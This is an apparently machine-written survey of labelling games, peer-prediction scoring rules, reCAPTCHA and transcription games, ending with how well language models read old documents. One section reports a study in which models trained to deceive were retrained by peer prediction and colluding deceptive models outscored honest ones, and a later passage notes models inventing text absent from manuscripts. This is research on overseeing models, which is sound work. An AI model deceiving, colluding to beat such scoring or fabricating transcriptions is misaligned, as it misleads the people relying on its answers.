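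A rough calculation suggests that this incentive is too weak. If a partner types a word with the same probability *p* that the model gives it, a player with only one guess can expect −*p* log₂ *p* points from that word. A word with a probability of 0.2 earns 2.3 points if it matches and 0.46 on average. A word with a probability of 0.02 earns 5.6 points if it matches but only 0.11 on average. For any two words with probabilities below about 0.37, the more common one has the higher average. A word ten times rarer than another earns only 3.3 more points for a match, whereas with Jain and Parkes's equal steps it would earn roughly ten times as many points as the other word. The logarithmic scale can still give players a reason to type their rare words first, if they have time to fall back on common ones.

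False words are also hard to predict, so two players who both knew a joke word or a published cheating strategy would earn the most points for the least relevant label. Awarding the extra points only after other pairs had matched on the same word would reduce that risk but delay the reward.

Weber and colleagues also suggested delaying matches on common words. "Frigate bird" could match immediately, while "black" would count only after, say, ten seconds. A pair has an average of only ten seconds for each of its 15 images, so the delay would give players a reason to look for rarer words. They could type "black" straight away and wait, but they would lose nothing by trying other words in the meantime. If neither player could think of a rarer word, the delay would only reduce the number of labels the operator collects.

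Weber and colleagues also suggested hiding the taboo words and showing only how many there are. A match on a hidden taboo word would score nothing, and all other matches would score equally. Players would probably start with less obvious words, and a program that can't see the image would lose its main source of information. A match that scored nothing would still confirm an existing label, which visible taboo words prevent, but players might find such matches irritating. The researchers tested none of their three ideas with players.

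*KissKissBan*, a three-player game by Ho, Chang and colleagues (2009), is the nearest thing to a test of hidden taboo words. Two players try to match as in the ESP Game, while a third, the blocker, tries to stop them. The blocker has seven seconds to list words that the pair may not use, and the pair cannot see the list. According to *Ask’nSeek*, a paper about a later labelling game, the labels from *KissKissBan* had higher entropy than those from an ESP Game baseline. Entropy rises when labels are spread more evenly over more words, even if the extra words are wrong.

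*ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) replaced matching with a game about telling similar pictures apart. One player gives clues to one picture in a set of three to nine similar ones, such as sailing boats, and the other has to pick it out. "Boat" is useless as a clue because it fits every picture in that set. Rarer clues earn more points, and a clue becomes taboo once players have given it three times. Twenty-four students played this game and 16 others played a copy of the ESP Game with the same 473 images. Ten more people then tried to identify images from unordered lists of their labels. They were right 88.7 percent of the time with labels from *ClueMeIn* and 68.0 percent with labels from the ESP Game copy.

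However, *ClueMeIn* had also produced 9.5 labels per image, compared with 4.4, and a longer list narrows the choice even if its words are no more specific. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of having more specific ones. The game also does little to elicit expert vocabulary, since "long beak" is a better clue than "woodcock" for a guesser who has never heard of the bird.

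Von Ahn and Dabbish proposed themed rooms for specialists in 2004 but did not build them. Players in a room for paintings might type the artist and the title. Students in a room for their university might type a professor's name where other players would type "man". Unlike new scoring rules, a themed room changes what players know about each other. A player in the art room knows that their partner chose it too, so an artist's name becomes a reasonable guess. But if anyone can join, players know only that their partner likes paintings. With an entrance test they would know more, but the room would be smaller, and in a small room the same people meet often enough to collude.

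An operator can also make assumptions about what players know, as in peer prediction, which uses other people's reports to reward honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, assume that more sophisticated people know what less sophisticated people believe, and use this to design payment rules that encourage effort and honest reports. This assumption would not hold in the snipe and woodcock case, because the expert cannot tell which woodcocks the beginner recognises.

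## Scoring rules that reward honest answers when the truth is unknown

Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules meant to reward an honest answer even when the partner will probably give a different one, as with the expert and the woodcock. The operator still has only the players' answers, but scores each answer by how well it predicts the partner's answer instead of whether the two match.

### Treating an answer as a forecast

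Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the first rule of this kind, for people who rate products and sellers. Each rater reports only what they observed. The system uses that report to forecast another rater's report, then scores that forecast against the actual report with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters earn the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe. One example awards 1 − (*x* − *f*)² points, where *f* is the forecast probability of an event and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

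In the example of the expert and the beginner, an honest beginner says "woodcock" for 25 of every 60 woodcocks and for none of the snipe. If the expert answers "woodcock", the system forecasts a 42 percent chance that the beginner will say "woodcock" too. If the expert answers "snipe", the system forecasts a zero percent chance that the beginner will say "woodcock". An expert who sees a woodcock then averages 0.76 points for saying so and 0.58 for saying "snipe". Under output agreement, with one point per match, the expert would average 0.42 for "woodcock" and 0.58 for "snipe". The honest answer usually fails to match, but it earns more when the forecast is scored because it gives the better forecast. The beginner also does best by being honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

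To calculate these forecasts, the operator has to know how common each bird is, how often each kind of player confuses one bird with another, and which player is the expert. The theory requires the players to know all this too. An operator who knows it has probably already tested players on pictures that somebody had identified.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If both players answer "snipe" to everything, the expert earns a full point per picture, compared with an average of 0.85 when both are honest.

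### The Bayesian truth serum

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways that later designers found to score players' answers without knowing in advance how those answers are related. They can ask the players or compare answers across several items.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) describes a scoring rule for games in which players give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the players collectively predicted. Players also earn points for accurate predictions.

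Suppose that 30 percent of players recognise a woodcock and expect 40 percent of the others to do so. The remaining 70 percent say "snipe" and expect only 5 percent to say "woodcock". The average prediction for "woodcock" is 15.5 percent, and the actual share is almost twice that. "Snipe" is less common than predicted, so the minority's answer scores higher. This works because people take their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Players can therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly, even if they believe they are in a minority.

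This holds only if there are many players, and they all start from the same beliefs and revise them correctly. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that Prelec's guarantee requires the number of people answering each item to grow without limit, while a labelling project can usually afford only a few answers per item. Other researchers have designed a version for small groups, but its players earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

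The second question is also inconvenient. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) expect operators to prefer rules that ask only for an answer, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. In a fast game, the second question would also take time that players could spend on another item.

### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

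Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule for yes/no questions compares players' answers across items. It requires two players who have answered one item in common and who have each answered at least one item that the other has not.

A player earns one point if both players give the same answer to the shared item. The player loses one point if their answer to one of their other items matches the partner's answer to a different item. The players are looking at different items in this second comparison, so it measures how often they would agree anyway.

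Suppose the correct answer is "no" for 80 percent of items, and players who look at an item judge it correctly 90 percent of the time. Two honest players agree on a shared item if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each says "no" to 74 percent of all items, so they agree across two different items with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.62. Their expected score is the difference, about 0.20 points. Two players who always say "no" agree in both cases, so they score zero.

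| What the two players do | Output agreement | Multi-task rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Both always say "no" | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "no" | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both look, then swap "yes" and "no" | 0.82 | 0.20 |

(A simplified formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof drops a factor of two and would give 0.10 for honest players.)

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that looking carefully and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives players a higher score. This holds even if players differ in skill and treat each item differently. Players would score the same if they both swapped "yes" and "no", but both would have to think of it. If each item has even a small chance of going to a trusted player who answers properly, honesty is essentially the only equilibrium. The operator does not need to know how common each answer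 is. The result does require that players not know which items they share or who their partner is, and that the items look alike until a player examines them.

The reward for honesty shrinks when one answer dominates. If 99 percent of items are "no" items, an honest player earns 0.013 points per item on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh would multiply the payments until they make up for the effort of looking, but that is harder in a game, where players may care little about points. Scores also depend heavily on chance. In the 80 percent example, honest players lose a point on about one item in nine, while players who always say "no" never do, so players would take a while to notice that honesty earns more points.

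A more serious problem is that the rule rewards any information the partners share, including information from the wrong source. Two players could judge photographs by brightness, or essays by length. If both paste in identical answers from the same chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, they agree on every shared item. They average 0.38 points, nearly twice as much as two honest players, because their mistakes coincide too. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that players make their mistakes independently. Shnayder and colleagues mention one proposed remedy, checking a random share of the answers against the truth.

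### More than two answers

The same rule works for longer lists of answers if seeing one answer always makes every other answer less likely for the partner. This condition is plausible for "Does this animal swim, fly or walk?" but not when some answers are easily confused.

Suppose a quarter of the pictures show apes, a quarter show monkeys and half show leopards. Players always recognise leopards, but they can tell apes from monkeys only 70 percent of the time. Two honest players average 0.415 points. If both answer "monkey" for every ape and monkey, they average 0.5, so the rule rewards vaguer answers.

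Shnayder and colleagues designed the Correlated Agreement mechanism for such cases. For each pair of answers *i* and *j*, the operator calculates

Δ(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that two players give these answers to the same item. If the difference is positive, the two answers go together more often than chance would explain, and the system counts them as agreeing. "Ape" and "monkey" now count as a match, and honest players average 0.5 points too.

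No strategy scores higher than honesty under this mechanism, and players who answer without looking always score lower. But players who call every ape a monkey score as high as those who tell the two apart, so an operator who wants the distinction has to rely on players to make it without extra reward. Shnayder and colleagues also prove that, for some patterns of confusion, no rule of this type can make honesty score strictly higher than every alternative.

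Such confusions are common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The original rule's condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more than three. On roughly half of all the questions, the new mechanism could reward students for distinguishing every grade.

An operator who does not know which answers tend to occur together can estimate this from the players' reports. The number of items that the proof shows to be sufficient grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. This is manageable when players choose among five grades, but hardly when they can type any word.

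### What people did when researchers paid them this way

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested a scoring rule derived from Miller and colleagues' original on 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers, who played 861 games. The workers played children on Halloween visiting a house that was equally likely to be one of two types. One type gave out M&M's 20 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and both gave out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown then paid the players according to a table that compared their claims.

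The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of the others' past claims, but could not talk. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown could not check. A fifth group played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Every player received their average payment per round as a bonus.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay if all name the same sweet | Outcome by the last rounds |
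|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three players, "M&M's" pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games had everyone claiming M&M's |
| 2. Three players, both sweets pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% had everyone claiming gummy bears |
| 3. Four players, no stable way to agree | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game was honest |
| 4. Four players, unanimity pays little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game was honest |
| 5. One player, flat pay | $0.90 | – | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

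Under the first two rules, no more than about 5 percent of games ended with everyone being honest. The third and fourth rules stopped most groups from settling on a single answer, but only 20 percent of players under the third rule and 16 percent under the fourth were honest throughout. More than half of those under the third rule answered almost at random at some point, perhaps because they couldn't understand the table.

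The result does not show that flat pay is better for labelling. These players could answer honestly without effort because they already knew which sweet they had. Someone labelling a difficult photograph has to examine it first, and flat pay gives them no reason to. The flat-pay players also saw no one else's claims, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of payment from that of having others to coordinate with. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that playing repeatedly with the same people may have changed behaviour too. They did not test the multi-task rule, but the fourth rule already made unanimity pay much less than honesty, and this was not enough to make players answer honestly.

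Other experiments have been more encouraging. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often when the Bayesian truth serum determined their reward. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which players did not settle on uninformative answers, but there were many possible answers, which makes it harder for players to coordinate.

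In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people more truthful. Lehmann does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. Part of the problem is that designers have obtained stronger guarantees by making the rules more complicated, and players cannot respond to an incentive they do not understand.

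Karger and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 1,284 people, scoring one group against the actual outcomes and another against the predictions of a separate team of expert forecasters. Both groups were more accurate than people who received no score, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Lehmann points out that the second group was predicting experts rather than one another. The trial therefore supports using a trusted group as a stand-in for the truth, but is weaker evidence about what happens when ordinary players score each other.

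### Yes/no answers to questions of degree

The guarantees described so far assume that players' impressions fall into the same few categories as the answers on the form. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) examines the case where players form a graded impression but must report it as "high" or "low".

In the main example, a player's impression of an essay is the sum of its quality, which is the same for both players, and a personal error. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The operator asks players to say "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A player with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but the partner's impression is probably closer to the average and has only a 48 percent chance of exceeding 0.1. Under output agreement, "low" is therefore more likely to earn the reward. When players just above the cutoff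 switch to "low", the effective cutoff rises to, say, 0.13. The players now just above it have the same reason to switch, and eventually everyone says "low". If the operator starts with a cutoff below 0, everyone ends up saying "high".

Something similar may have happened under Gao and colleagues' second payment rule. The rule paid the same for both sweets, but gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55 percent, and players who stopped answering honestly nearly always switched to claiming gummy bears.

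The multi-task rule can prevent this slide, but the operator often cannot choose where the cutoff settles. Suppose a teacher wants "high" to mean an impression above 1. A player just below that cutoff expects the partner to say "high" 34 percent of the time, versus 24 percent for essays in general. Because the rule rewards agreement beyond the usual rate, the player gains by saying "high" too. The cutoff falls until it reaches 0, the only value at which nobody gains by moving it. For a question such as "Is this image violent?", the labels would depend on the scoring rule as well as on the operator's definition of violence.

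Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for "low", "medium" or "high" under a version of Correlated Agreement, then converting the answers to two categories. This gives the operator more cutoffs to choose from, although the researchers have shown this only mathematically.

### Language models as players

People struggle to understand these rules, but a developer can train a language model directly on the score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train models when nobody can reliably check their answers.

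Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, does not judge the answers but predicts them. It estimates the probability of one participant's exact text, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, the source, earns

log *P*(target's answer, given source's answer) − log *P*(target's answer),

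where the target is the participant whose text the expert is predicting. If reading the source's answer makes the target's text a hundred times more probable, the source earns log 100, or about 4.6 points. Every participant takes a turn as the source for each of the others, and the system adds up the points. The expert also sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how they tend to respond.

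For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues combined existing tests into a set of 37,079 questions and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore the accuracy, they generated answers with four copies of the original Llama model, one of which was told to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to grade the answers. The same training had little effect on models that had not first been trained to deceive.

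Smaller experts often did better in the evaluations too. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a capable expert working out most of the answer itself, so that a participant's answer changes its prediction very little. A weak expert relies more on the participant's answer, so its prediction improves or worsens more. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, meaning wrong answers tended to score slightly higher. When a model of that size graded the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

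In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model across 36 pairings of expert and participant. The honest version scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the pairing. They advise developers to choose an expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth in practice.

When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area, the correlation between the two was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

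The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts agree on how probable every combination of answers is. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. A second theorem allows them to disagree within limits, provided there are enough of both and their beliefs come from the same population. If the two constants that limit the disagreement add up to 1, four answers are possible, and the operator accepts an error of 0.1 points with 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts, whereas the training experiment used four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may still work, but the evidence for that is experimental.

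Neither theorem covers participants that deceive together. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. "Honest" here means only that a model reports the answer it arrived at. If all the participants have learned the same falsehood, repeating it earns points because it helps the expert predict the others' answers.

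*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same score for a different purpose. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's. Each earlier model then trains on its own answer, with more weight if that answer did little to predict the group's. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, without any labels. The weighting is puzzling because it gives the most reinforcement to the answers that fit the group's worst. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training does not explain the gains, but it is unclear why this version works better.

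## Checking players with known answers: reCAPTCHA and transcription

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers when nobody has the correct ones. An operator who already knows some of the answers can mix those questions in with the open ones and keep only the work of people who get the known ones right. reCAPTCHA, a security check rather than a game, did this on tens of thousands of websites. Its users wanted to buy a ticket or open an email account, and most typed a pair of words and moved on. A game usually has fewer people who each do much more, which makes known answers harder to use.

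### How reCAPTCHA settled a word

Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page, and the system marked a word as suspicious if the programs read it differently or if it was not in an English dictionary. Von Ahn and colleagues found that roughly 96 percent of the suspicious words had been misread by at least one program. The system accepted the other words without human review because the programs had read 99.74 percent of them correctly.

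reCAPTCHA then showed each suspicious word beside a control word, whose correct spelling was already known. It distorted both words and put them in random order. If a visitor got the control word right, their spelling of the suspicious word counted as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a spelling needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted.

| Who gave the same spelling | Votes | Result |
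|---|---|---|
| Two people and one program | 2.5 | Accepted |
| Two people, neither program | 2 | Another person reads the word |
| One person and both programs | 2 | Another person reads the word |
| The first three people, neither program | 3 | Accepted, and the word becomes a control word |

Two people were enough to settle 68 percent of the suspicious words, meaning at least one program had already suggested the winning spelling. Another 18 percent needed three people, and 14 percent needed four or more. Visitors could also reject a pair of words and ask for another. If six visitors rejected a word before any spelling had won, the system discarded it as unreadable. A final processing step corrected some predictable human mistakes.

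### What the 99.1 percent measures

The test of reCAPTCHA's accuracy used 50 articles from *New York Times* issues of five different years between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors in 24,080 words, an accuracy of 99.1 percent, compared with 83.5 percent for standard text-recognition software. Any mistake that reCAPTCHA shared with the professional transcribers would have counted as correct, because the test inspected only the words where they differed.

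The 99.1 percent is the accuracy of the whole system, including the many words that no visitor saw. Von Ahn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the words in a book were suspicious. At that rate, people would have read about 6,020 words in the test articles, and the system would have accepted the other 18,060 from the programs. If 0.26 percent of the accepted words were wrong, they account for 47 errors. The other 169 errors would then be in the words that people read, which puts accuracy on those words at about 97 percent.

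This estimate assumes that the figures of a quarter and 0.26 percent also hold for the test articles. The quarter looks about right, because both programs were wrong on the same 7.3 percent of the words, and if they were equally accurate, at least one was wrong on about 26 percent.

The estimate also understates the readers' accuracy because it attributes every remaining error to them. The most common errors arose because the programs had divided a line into words badly or had missed words, and readers could not correct a word that the system never showed them. If half of the 169 errors came from these faults, the readers' accuracy was about 98.6 percent.

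Even at 97 percent accuracy, the readers contributed more than the overall figures suggest, because by the same arithmetic the standard software was right on only about 35 percent of the 6,020 doubtful words. But an operator who sends players only difficult words should expect accuracy closer to 97 percent than 99.

### What a correct control word proves

Suppose 90 percent of visitors read carefully and get any word right 97 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent type nonsense for both words. Without a control word, 87 percent of the answers to the unknown word would be right. A control word screens out all the nonsense, which raises the figure to 97 percent. The remaining 3 percent are careful readers' mistakes, which the control word can't correct.

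Now suppose the 10 percent guess which word is the control, type that one properly, and type nonsense for the other. Nearly half of them get through, and the accuracy of the accepted answers falls to about 92 percent. If they could always tell which word was the control, nearly all would get through. reCAPTCHA made the control word difficult to identify by taking both words from scanned pages and using only control words that both programs had misread.

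Visitors typed the control word correctly 96.1 percent of the time, so a single pass was little evidence of how careful a particular visitor was. A failure was more informative, because visitors who failed and tried again within 30 seconds passed only 89.9 percent of the time. They were therefore about two and a half times as likely to fail as an average visitor, which would not happen if every failure were a random slip. Still, nine out of ten passed the second time, so an operator who banned people after one failure would lose mostly honest readers.

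Some failures reflected limited knowledge of English. Pass rates were 97.1 to 97.4 percent in English-speaking countries and 92.6 to 96.9 percent elsewhere.

Control words also tended to be easier than the hardest unknown words. A word could become a control word only if the first three people to read it agreed. This excluded the 14 percent of suspicious words that needed four or more answers, which were the words readers were most likely to get wrong. Operators in other fields will have the same problem if they choose known-answer items on which everybody agrees. For example, testing players on clear photographs of a woodcock doesn't show whether they can identify a blurred one.

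### When wrong answers become control words

Visitors supplied the answers to reCAPTCHA's control words, so a wrong answer could be used to test later visitors, even if everyone answered in good faith. If 30 percent of people misread a worn word in the same way, the first three readers will all make that mistake about 3 percent of the time. If 60 percent misread it that way, this rises to 22 percent. When all three make the mistake, the word becomes a control word unless one of the programs gave the same wrong reading. From then on, people who read the word correctly fail the check, and the system also discards their answers to the other word.

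Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that attacking the system with large numbers of false answers was infeasible. To create a false control word, an attacker has to pass three existing ones. With more than 100,000 possible control words, a program that guesses would succeed once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

That calculation does not cover people, who can read the control word and type something false for the unknown word. Suppose a group agrees to type the same joke word whenever they think they have spotted the unknown one. If they supply 1 percent of the recorded answers, they will give all of the first three answers to one word in a million. reCAPTCHA was settling about four million suspicious words a day, so the group would create about four false control words daily. With 10 percent of the answers, they would create about 4,000.

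They would also damage the transcripts, because the joke word sometimes reaches three votes first even when honest readers answer too. If the group supplies 10 percent of the answers and honest readers always agree, this happens to between 0.4 and 0.9 percent of the suspicious words, depending on whether a program supports the honest spelling.

One of reCAPTCHA's defences against guessing programs would also have limited the harm from a joke word. The system showed every control word equally often, so "today" appeared no more often than "abridged". Thousands of images with the same false answer would therefore, together, have appeared only as often as any other single word among more than 100,000. A group that used many different false words would have avoided this limit, but its members would have needed a shared rule so that they all typed the same word for the same image.

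The joke words in Google Image Labeler spread without any such planning, and that game had no known-answer items to stop them.

### Transcription as a game

In February 2011, the National Library of Finland and the company Microtask launched Digitalkoot, a set of games in which players corrected machine-read text from old newspapers. The name comes from *talkoot*, a Finnish tradition of building houses together, according to *Bibliothèques numériques et gamification* (2015), a French survey of games in digital libraries.

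*Digitising Finnish history using crowdsourced volunteers* (Miettinen, 2012), Microtask's own account, estimates the accuracy at over 99 percent, based on two long articles picked at random. In one, the software had misread 228 of 1,467 words, and 14 were still wrong after the players had finished. In the other, the software had misread 118 of 516 words, and one was still wrong.

Accuracy across the two articles rose from about 83 percent to 99.2 percent. The players reduced errors by about 96 percent, compared with about 95 percent for reCAPTCHA. But errors cluster on badly printed pages, so another pair of articles could have given a noticeably different result. The 99.2 percent also includes words that the software had read correctly, so the players' accuracy on the difficult words was probably lower.

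The French survey values the work done by October 2012 at between €31,000 and €55,000, based on what a contractor would have charged per page. The cost of developing and running the games would have to be subtracted from that.

One Digitalkoot player spent more than an hour and a half typing wrong words on purpose. To guard against such players, the game gave every new player only items with known answers, then gradually reduced the share of these items once the player had shown that they were trying. A player who typed nonsense from the start would therefore never reach the real work. However, a spammer who knows that the tests come mainly at the start can play honestly for a while and then type nonsense, and the operator's protection then depends on how many tests remain. Miettinen is therefore too optimistic in writing that even a spammer who understood the mechanism could not cheat it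 because players cannot see which items are tests.

Seidman, Flanagan and colleagues, who built two typing games for a group of natural history libraries, decided not to check players with known-answer words. Someone who plays for hours will see the same test words again, recognise them, and can then type nonsense for the rest. A game also has to tell players immediately whether they are right. If each player types one known and one unknown word, about half of the typing mistakes will be in the unknown word, and the game will reward those mistakes as correct answers.

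Comparing players with earlier players does not solve this either. The system marks the first person to type a word correctly as wrong because there is no earlier answer to match. After many people have typed the word, the system has stored so many mistakes that a new player's mistake may match one of them and be accepted.

Seidman and colleagues instead checked answers against the parts of a word on which two text-recognition programs agreed. Suppose one program reads "rnorning" and the other "mornlng". Both readings contain "orn" followed by "ng", so the game accepts any answer that contains those letters in that order. It would accept "morning" and reject "evening". It would also accept "mornong", because the mistake falls in the part the programs disagreed about.

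In effect, part of every word served as a known answer, so players could not learn to recognise the test words, and nonsense typed for a difficult word would nearly always fail. In a sample of more than 500 words, simply comparing a player's answer with the programs' readings would have rejected 52 percent of correct answers. Accepting answers that contained the letters shared by the programs' readings cut this to 3 percent. The remaining failures occurred when both programs had misread the same letter. The game saved answers that only just failed, so that later players could confirm them. It discarded answers unrelated to the programs' readings, which kept players from planting nonsense words to match later.

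The games, *Smorball* and *Beanstalk*, came out in June 2015 and attracted 5,327 players in just under six months. The players typed over 140,000 words but completed only 7,821, or about one for every 18 typed. They finished 330 of the libraries' 48 million scanned pages. At first, at least four players had to agree on a word, and some words needed 12 attempts or more. The team lowered the required agreement about five months after the launch but had not yet checked how this affected accuracy.

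### Speech scored by edit distance

Two people who transcribe the same recording will rarely type exactly the same text, so a game that rewards only perfect matches would reward almost nobody. Liem, Zhang and Chen (2011), in *An Iterative Dual Pathway Structure for Speech-to-Text Transcription*, gave partial credit based on edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

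They cut recordings into ten-second clips and assigned each player to one of two paths. Players could see and edit what the last two people on their own path had written, but never saw the other path. The game compared each player's text with the two latest versions on the hidden path, giving 60 percent of the weight to the newer one. If *D* is the average edit distance and *N* the average length of those two versions, the player earned

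10 × (1 − *D*/*N*),

rounded to a whole number. Suppose the speaker says "where shall I go", but both hidden versions read "where should I go". The distance is 3 and the length is 17, so the correct transcript earns 8 points and the wrong one earns 10.

Liem's thesis, *Designing a Transcription Game* (2011), showed that it is an equilibrium for every player to enter the most accurate transcript they can. Each player's incentive to be accurate depends on the players on the other path also being accurate.

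The game first compared players' transcripts with a computer's, and it threw out any version that differed from the comparison text by more than half. This made it hard for players to agree to type the same nonsense for every clip. The computer's transcript served as a rough known answer, although a bad one could have led the game to throw out good work. A clip was finished when the last two versions on each path all matched.

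In one week, 147 Harvard undergraduates produced 549 transcripts. The results had a word accuracy of 96.6 percent. Software at the time, such as Google Voice's voicemail transcription, reached 78 to 86 percent, and professional services advertised up to 99 percent.

Players who transcribed clips from scratch in a separate version reached 93.6 percent. But they worked on different recordings and received random scores, so the gap could be due to the clips or the scoring rather than the chance to improve other people's work. Liem and colleagues suspected that the clips in the separate version were easier.

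Players' edits often improved the transcripts. One clip's transcript began as "red, red, red!", became "Fred, Fred, Fred!" and ended correctly as "Rhett, Rhett, Rhett!". But when players changed an incorrect transcript, they made it less accurate more than a third of the time.

Agreement did not guarantee accuracy either. Players finished eleven clips as early as the rules allowed, after two versions on each path, and 4 percent of the words in those clips were wrong. Four matching transcripts were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people on the same path had seen each other's text. Players on both paths also made the same kinds of mistakes. They corrected the speaker's grammar, swapped "a" and "the", and wrote "gonna" to capture the tone. Requiring more agreement would not remove these errors, but clearer instructions might.

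### How well machines read in 2025 and 2026

In 2008, Manuel Blum, one of reCAPTCHA's inventors, told Scientific American in *If You Use the Web, You May Have Already Been Enlisted as a Human Scanner* that "We'll get a few good years out of reCAPTCHAs." The inventors reasoned that any program able to pass the test would at least be better at digitising books, because the control words were ones that existing software misread.

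*Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with human research assistants at transcribing German patents printed between 1877 and 1918. The model's transcription was closer to the correct text in 27 of 41 files. It had trouble mainly with the long *s*, an old letter form that looks like an *f*.

Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, a November 2025 post in a newsletter for historians, reports a test on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67 percent of characters wrong, or 0.69 percent not counting errors in capitalization and punctuation. Experienced typists in a 1980s study got an average of 0.95 percent wrong when copying typewritten pages, which are easier to read. The model cost about one cent a page.

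Results are much worse on less familiar material. *METATR* (2026) tests models on documents in many languages, and *ATHAAR* (2026) uses medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts.

| Material | Model | Characters wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English handwriting, 18th and 19th centuries | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | Generative History |
| Print, many languages | Gemini 3 Pro | 17.6% | *METATR* |
| Handwriting, many languages | Gemini 3 Pro | 28.5% | *METATR* |
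| Medieval Arabic manuscripts | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3–21.7% | *ATHAAR* |

These were the best results in each test, but progress has been fast and newer models may do better. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not produce a reasonable transcription of medieval court records. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably, but for nine others it produced text that was not in the manuscript.

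Invented text is harder to notice than the garbled letters of older software because it reads well. *CHURRO* (2025) describes a model that could not read a Dutch letter but recognised that it was a letter and wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). The same study found that 2 of 50 reference transcriptions left out part of the page, so a model or player that transcribed those pages in full would have lost marks.

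Historians have also revived reCAPTCHA's first step, which was to compare machine transcriptions and flag the words on which they differ. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (Generative History, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's transcription of about 10,000 words with those of two other models and had a person check every disagreement. This caught 106 of the 139 errors, not counting capitalization and punctuation. About 0.34 percent of the words on which the models agreed were wrong, close to the 0.26 percent for reCAPTCHA's two programs in 2008. The main gain is that people now have to check only 4 percent of the words instead of a quarter.

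All three models made the same 33 remaining errors. In about a third of these, they modernised an old spelling, for example by changing "Mooss" to "Moose". Liem and colleagues' players had similarly written down what a speaker should have said.

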